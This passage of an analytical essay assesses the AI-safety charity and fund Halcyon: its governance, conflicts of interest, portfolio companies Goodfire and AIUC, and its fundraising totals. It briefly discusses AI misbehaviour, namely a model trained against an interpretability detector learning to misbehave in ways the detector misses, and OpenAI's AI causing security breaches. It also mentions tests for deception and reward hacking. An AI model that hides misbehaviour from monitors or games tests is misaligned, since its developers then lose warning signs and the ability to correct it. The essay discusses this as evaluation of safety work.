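McCormick also likes companies to appoint independent directors with a record of caring about social consequences. Such directors can turn out to have too little power or too much. Variant notes that OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in 2023, and that five days later he was back and the directors responsible were gone. Fortune (2026) describes a Harvard Law paper about the opposite problem, the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's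 social mission. According to the paper, directors like these can hurt investors and even defeat the mission they are supposed to protect.

Weakness is the more likely problem in a startup, because the founders and investors can usually replace an ordinary director. Halcyon has the most influence when it is a company's first investor and the founders are still writing the rules, but it may be unable to defend those rules once larger investors arrive. McCormick also seems to treat both measures as good signs rather than conditions, since he asks only that founders be curious about them. In October 2025 he said Halcyon would soon release a study of how companies can stay on mission as they grow. Halcyon does not appear to have released it by December 2026.

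### Who decides, and for whom

McCormick, who makes the fund's decisions alone, told The Delphi Podcast that he has no doctorate in AI and relies heavily on technical advisers. The advisory board also includes founders of the UK institute behind the Alignment Project and a former president of Y Combinator. He said he turns to his advisers when he is "hung up" on a deal. That helps with difficult decisions, but it doesn't catch his mistakes on deals he feels sure about.

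The charity has a few more people who could object. For 2024, Grantable lists McCormick and a head of operations as paid staff, plus an unpaid secretary and an unpaid director who each worked about an hour a week. That is normal for a small charity, but it leaves little time to check McCormick's decisions when the charity's interests differ from the fund's.

The charity and the fund could have conflicting interests in several ways, apart from the temptation to steer an undecided founder toward starting a company. For example, if the charity funded a free tool that competed with a company in the fund's portfolio, the grant might be good for the public and bad for the fund's investors. The fund also draws on the charity's contacts and on McCormick's time. Lucido Data, which also summarizes tax filings, puts his total pay from the charity at $306,214 in 2024, when he worked there 40 hours a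 week. Donors could reasonably ask how he has divided his time since the fund began, and who has paid for it.

There is a good case for keeping the charity and the fund together. A founder can get advice, a grant and an investment from people who already know the project, and many donors will be glad if private capital pays for safety work that the charity could not afford. McCormick says that all the fund's investors share its mission and that he owns no stock in the leading AI companies.

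None of this replaces a written policy, and Halcyon does not appear to have published one on conflicts of interest between the charity and the fund. US charities must state on their annual tax return whether they have a conflict-of-interest policy, but neither Grantable nor Lucido Data includes Halcyon's answer. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) guides directors, advisers and staff even in situations that only appear to involve a conflict. Hewlett is a far larger charity, but Halcyon could cover the main points in a page or two. Donors would want to know who decides when McCormick has a stake in the outcome, whether the fund pays for the charity's help, and whether the charity receives any of the fund's profits.

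## What the organizations it backed show so far

No evaluation of Halcyon has been published, so the best evidence of its judgment is what the organizations it backed have done. Two companies, Goodfire and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, have the fullest public histories. McCormick chose both as examples in his interview, so they have probably done better than most of the others.

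### Goodfire

Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, a recruiting company backed by Goldman Sachs, when he began to worry about advanced AI. He and the colleague who led RippleMatch's AI work left with the help of Halcyon's grant. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that the two came across mechanistic interpretability at Halcyon's retreat. Researchers in this field study what happens inside an AI model between receiving a question and answering it, and try to find the internal parts that produce a particular behavior so that they can predict or change it.

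The colleague was evidently Dan Balsam, who became Goodfire's chief technology officer. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) also introduces the chief scientist, Tom McGrath, who had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. Two people who knew how to build a company joined someone who knew the science, which is the combination Neel Nanda recommends to newcomers.

Lightspeed led that first round in August 2024. McCormick says Halcyon also invested, though Deng does not name it among the investors. Startup Intros (2026) reports that Goodfire raised $207 million over three rounds, which implies about $50 million for the second, in 2025. Anthropic took part in that round, its first direct investment in another company according to Longterm Wiki. The third round, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

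It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Halcyon. Work-Bench, a venture firm that backed Goodfire from the start, had known Ho for more than eight years and had already invested in RippleMatch. Ho could probably have raised money for almost any sensible company. Halcyon more likely influenced when he left and what he chose to work on, and McCormick's account supports both. If interpretability turns out to matter a great deal, steering a capable founder toward it was worth far more than the grant.

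### Safer models or better products

Goodfire sells tools for inspecting and changing AI models. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company used interpretability during training to halve how often a language model made things up. Goodfire also identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a biology model. In September 2026 Ai2, the research institute behind the open Olmo models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behavior to individual training examples and tested fixes.

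Goodfire argues that safety and usefulness go together, because nobody can trust a model with important work until they can understand and correct it. The results so far are better evidence of usefulness than of safety. A model that makes fewer things up is more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions. Tracing bad behavior to its source in the training data is closer to what safety researchers want, because a developer could then remove the harmful examples before training the next model.

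Using these tools in training could also backfire. If a developer rewards a model whenever an internal detector finds nothing wrong, the model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the detector misses. The developer would then have lost a warning sign, possibly without knowing it.

Researchers also disagree about how much anyone understands about neural networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, published a 26,000-word post arguing that the networks are less tangled than they look. One of his examples was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats. Researchers had taken such neurons as a sign of hopeless complexity, but Cammarata argued that this one detected a V shape that cars and cats share. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier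 to understand* (2026), some readers called the post the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that it gives the public too optimistic a view, since by his estimate more than 99.99% of what goes on inside the best models is still unexplained.

Goodfire also has evidence from language models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That suggests a fairly small part of the activity accounts for most of the model's predictive ability, which should make the model easier to explain. The post praises the research but points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on their private models.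 It also notes that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate bad behavior in situations nobody had tested. An explanation that fits a neuron's behavior on ordinary text might fail in those situations.

Another leading team has moved away from the kind of goal Goodfire is pursuing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems. They may be wrong, and it is useful for somebody to keep pursuing the harder goal. But that goal makes Goodfire a riskier bet on safety than its valuation suggests, because the company could earn a lot from partial tools even if it never achieves full understanding.

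### Insurance for AI agents

Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, was already exploring insurance when Halcyon gave him a career-transition grant, so Halcyon probably influenced his idea less than it did Ho's. He founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani. Fortune (2025) reported its launch that July with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman's firm NFDG. McCormick says Halcyon also invested.

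AIUC's customers are mostly young companies that sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. These companies want to sell to large corporations, which worry that an agent will leak data or misstate a company policy to a customer and get them sued. AIUC offers the seller an audit, a certificate and insurance for the agent, so that the corporation can buy it with less fear of a loss.

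McCormick argues that insurers have to measure a risk before they can price it, and then have a reason to reduce it. In a made-up example, an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim, so the expected cost is $100,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the chance saves the insurer $50,000 a year, and the insurer can pass some of that on as a lower premium. If the safeguard costs the agent's maker less than the discount, the maker will install it even if no law requires it.

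This works best when an insurer has many similar past claims to learn from. Car insurers have millions, but AI agents change every few months, so last year's claims may be of little use in judging this year's product. AIUC's audits could fill part of the gap if they test for the failures that later cause losses.

McCormick's favorite precedent is the seat belt. He told The Delphi Podcast that carmakers left belts out for a long time, until insurers insisted on them. Governments deserve more of the credit. Some American carmakers offered belts as an option in the 1950s, several states began to require them in the early 1960s, and a federal rule required them in new cars from 1968. Insurers did campaign for safer cars. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic belts, State Farm challenged the decision and won at the Supreme Court in 1983. But State Farm was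 defending a regulation, and its premiums had not been enough to get the equipment into every car. The precedent is therefore better evidence that insurers can help regulators than that they can replace them.

Insurance also gives insurers too little financial reason to prevent the largest disasters. AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer's expected payout under a $50 million policy is at most $50,000 a year, so its incentive to prevent the pandemic is 20,000 times too small. Raising the limit would help only up to a point, because no insurer could pay for a disaster on that scale, and one flaw in a popular model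 could produce claims from hundreds of customers at once.

Insurance looks promising for data leaks and bad advice, but weak for the catastrophes that led McCormick to leave venture capital. Some safeguards will help with both. An auditor who makes a company limit what its AI agents can access reduces the damage from ordinary errors and from a system that people can no longer control. But the protection against catastrophe is a by-product, and the insurer has no reason to pay extra for it.

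### Will customers pay for safety?

McCormick finds it encouraging that ordinary venture firms want to invest in these companies. He says many Silicon Valley investors associate the term "AI safety" with tinfoil hats but are keen on tools that make models more steerable or on insurance for agents. He expects every Fortune 500 company to become a customer of the companies he backs.

Investment shows that investors expect customers, which is weaker evidence of demand than sales. It also matters which dangers buyers have in mind. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes AIUC as saying that corporations hesitate because of harm to their customers, lost revenue, trouble with regulators and damage to their reputation. Each of these costs the buyer money, while a disaster that nobody would trace back to the buyer does not.

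Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, runs the Safe AI Fund, which has also invested in AIUC. He makes the fullest case for profit in *How profits can drive AI safety*. He argues that people board planes without hesitation because decades of work have made flying safe, and that cybersecurity became a $300 billion industry by making the internet trustworthy enough for business. He thinks AI safety can grow in the same way, and that philanthropy and regulation will not be enough without that growth.

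Aviation supports Ralston's case less well than he suggests, since regulators license the aircraft and public investigators examine the crashes. Although he invests in safety companies, he also concedes his critics' main point, writing that "purely profit-driven solutions" are unlikely to work against threats to human existence from misaligned AI or against permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance.

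A good argument for developing safety tools commercially is still that customers might pay for a tool because it fixes everyday problems, and the same tool might later work on severe ones. Goodfire is the best candidate among Halcyon's companies, because a method for finding out why a model invents facts might also show whether it is deceiving people. Only tests on deception, not sales figures, can establish whether it does.

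OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are the clearest sign so far that an AI developer will pay for safety tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. But these talks came after the breaches, and a developer that waits for an accident before buying safety tools will be too late to prevent the worst accidents.

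Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable some other way. This could be one of the "expensive choices" that McCormick looks for in founders, but it could also be a bet that Goodfire will soon be worth more than $5 billion.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine the company's models and safeguards, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, is also an investor in Goodfire, which puts Goodfire in an awkward position.

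Transluce's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what its designers wanted). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises independent findings for the public as well as for the company. Apollo's terms let it publish unfavorable results, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information.

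Transluce is a nonprofit that Halcyon may have backed. Granted AI lists it, along with an organization called Fathom, in the portfolio of Halcyon's venture fund. A fund cannot own shares in a nonprofit, so the listing probably confuses grants with investments, and Halcyon's role is unclear. Transluce is a useful comparison even if Halcyon had no part in it. OpenAI has good reason to pay a company that fixes its training runs. It has less reason to pay for public criticism of its safety tests, and critics who depended on its money would be less credible. Halcyon's willingness to fund nonprofits therefore matters most for work that checks on AI companies from outside.

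### What the totals count

In October 2025 McCormick said Halcyon had started 16 organizations and companies in two years and helped them raise about $250 million. Later figures are higher but harder to date. McCormick's own profile, which Founder Lodge copies, gives more than 20 organizations and more than $300 million raised. Granted AI reports 20 organizations and over $350 million raised, again without a source.

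Goodfire alone makes these totals hard to interpret. It had raised about $57 million by the time of the interview, or 23% of the $250 million if McCormick counted all of it. Adding the $150 million it raised in February 2026 brings the portfolio's total to at least $400 million, more than half of it Goodfire's. Both later figures, as stated, are below $400 million, so they probably predate that round or exclude it. One investor's decision about one company could have raised the total by more than half without any change at the other organizations.

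Some of the money might also have reached the field anyway. A donor who supports a new safety nonprofit may have given less to an older one. But a venture firm that invests in Goodfire would otherwise probably have backed some other software company, so most of that money is new to AI safety. Several backers can also count the same success. Both Halcyon and the Safe AI Fund could count AIUC's $15 million, though neither led the round.

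Halcyon's counterfactual impact depends on how many of the organizations would not exist without it. Nobody has published that number, so the table below is only an illustration. It combines the October 2025 figures with two guesses at the number, a quarter and three quarters of the 16 organizations. The "equal rounds" column assumes every organization raised the same amount. The last two columns count Goodfire's $57 million separately and divide the rest equally among the other 15.

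| Share that needed Halcyon | Organizations | Equal rounds | If Goodfire is one of them | If Goodfire is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 4 | $62.5 million | $95.6 million | $51.5 million |
| Three quarters | 12 | $187.5 million | $198.5 million | $154.4 million |

Under the lower guess, the answer nearly doubles depending on whether Ho would have started Goodfire without Halcyon. A few careful interviews with founders would be more informative than another update to the total. The table also classifies each organization as either needing Halcyon or not, but in many cases Halcyon's most likely effect is that someone started six months earlier or chose a better problem.

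Even a perfect answer would be in dollars, which don't measure how much an organization reduces risk. Goodfire's $207 million pays for research that may or may not make powerful models controllable. A nonprofit with $2 million could do more good by persuading one government to stockpile masks. If a company's product mostly helps AI sell faster, more funding could even make its effect on risk worse.

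Less is publicly known about the smaller investments. Founder Lodge lists Halcyon as an investor in Asymmetric Security, which raised $4.2 million in January 2026. McCormick's profile on another site lists Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid Computing, Haize Labs and Musubi, but it combines the fund's investments with earlier ones. Lucid Computing may be the most interesting to people who want the option of slowing AI down. Its technology verifies where in the world an AI model is running, which inspectors would want to know under an international agreement.

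McCormick's totals count organizations that Halcyon helped start, and do not show how many are still operating. Among 16 or 20 young organizations, a few have probably closed or stalled. That would not count against Halcyon, since a funder whose projects all survive is probably choosing safe ones. But a reader who knows only the successes cannot tell whether Goodfire is typical of Halcyon's choices or a lucky exception. The five-year bet that Oliver Habryka offered Ryan Kidd would be a fairer test, because it covers seven organizations that Kidd named in advance.
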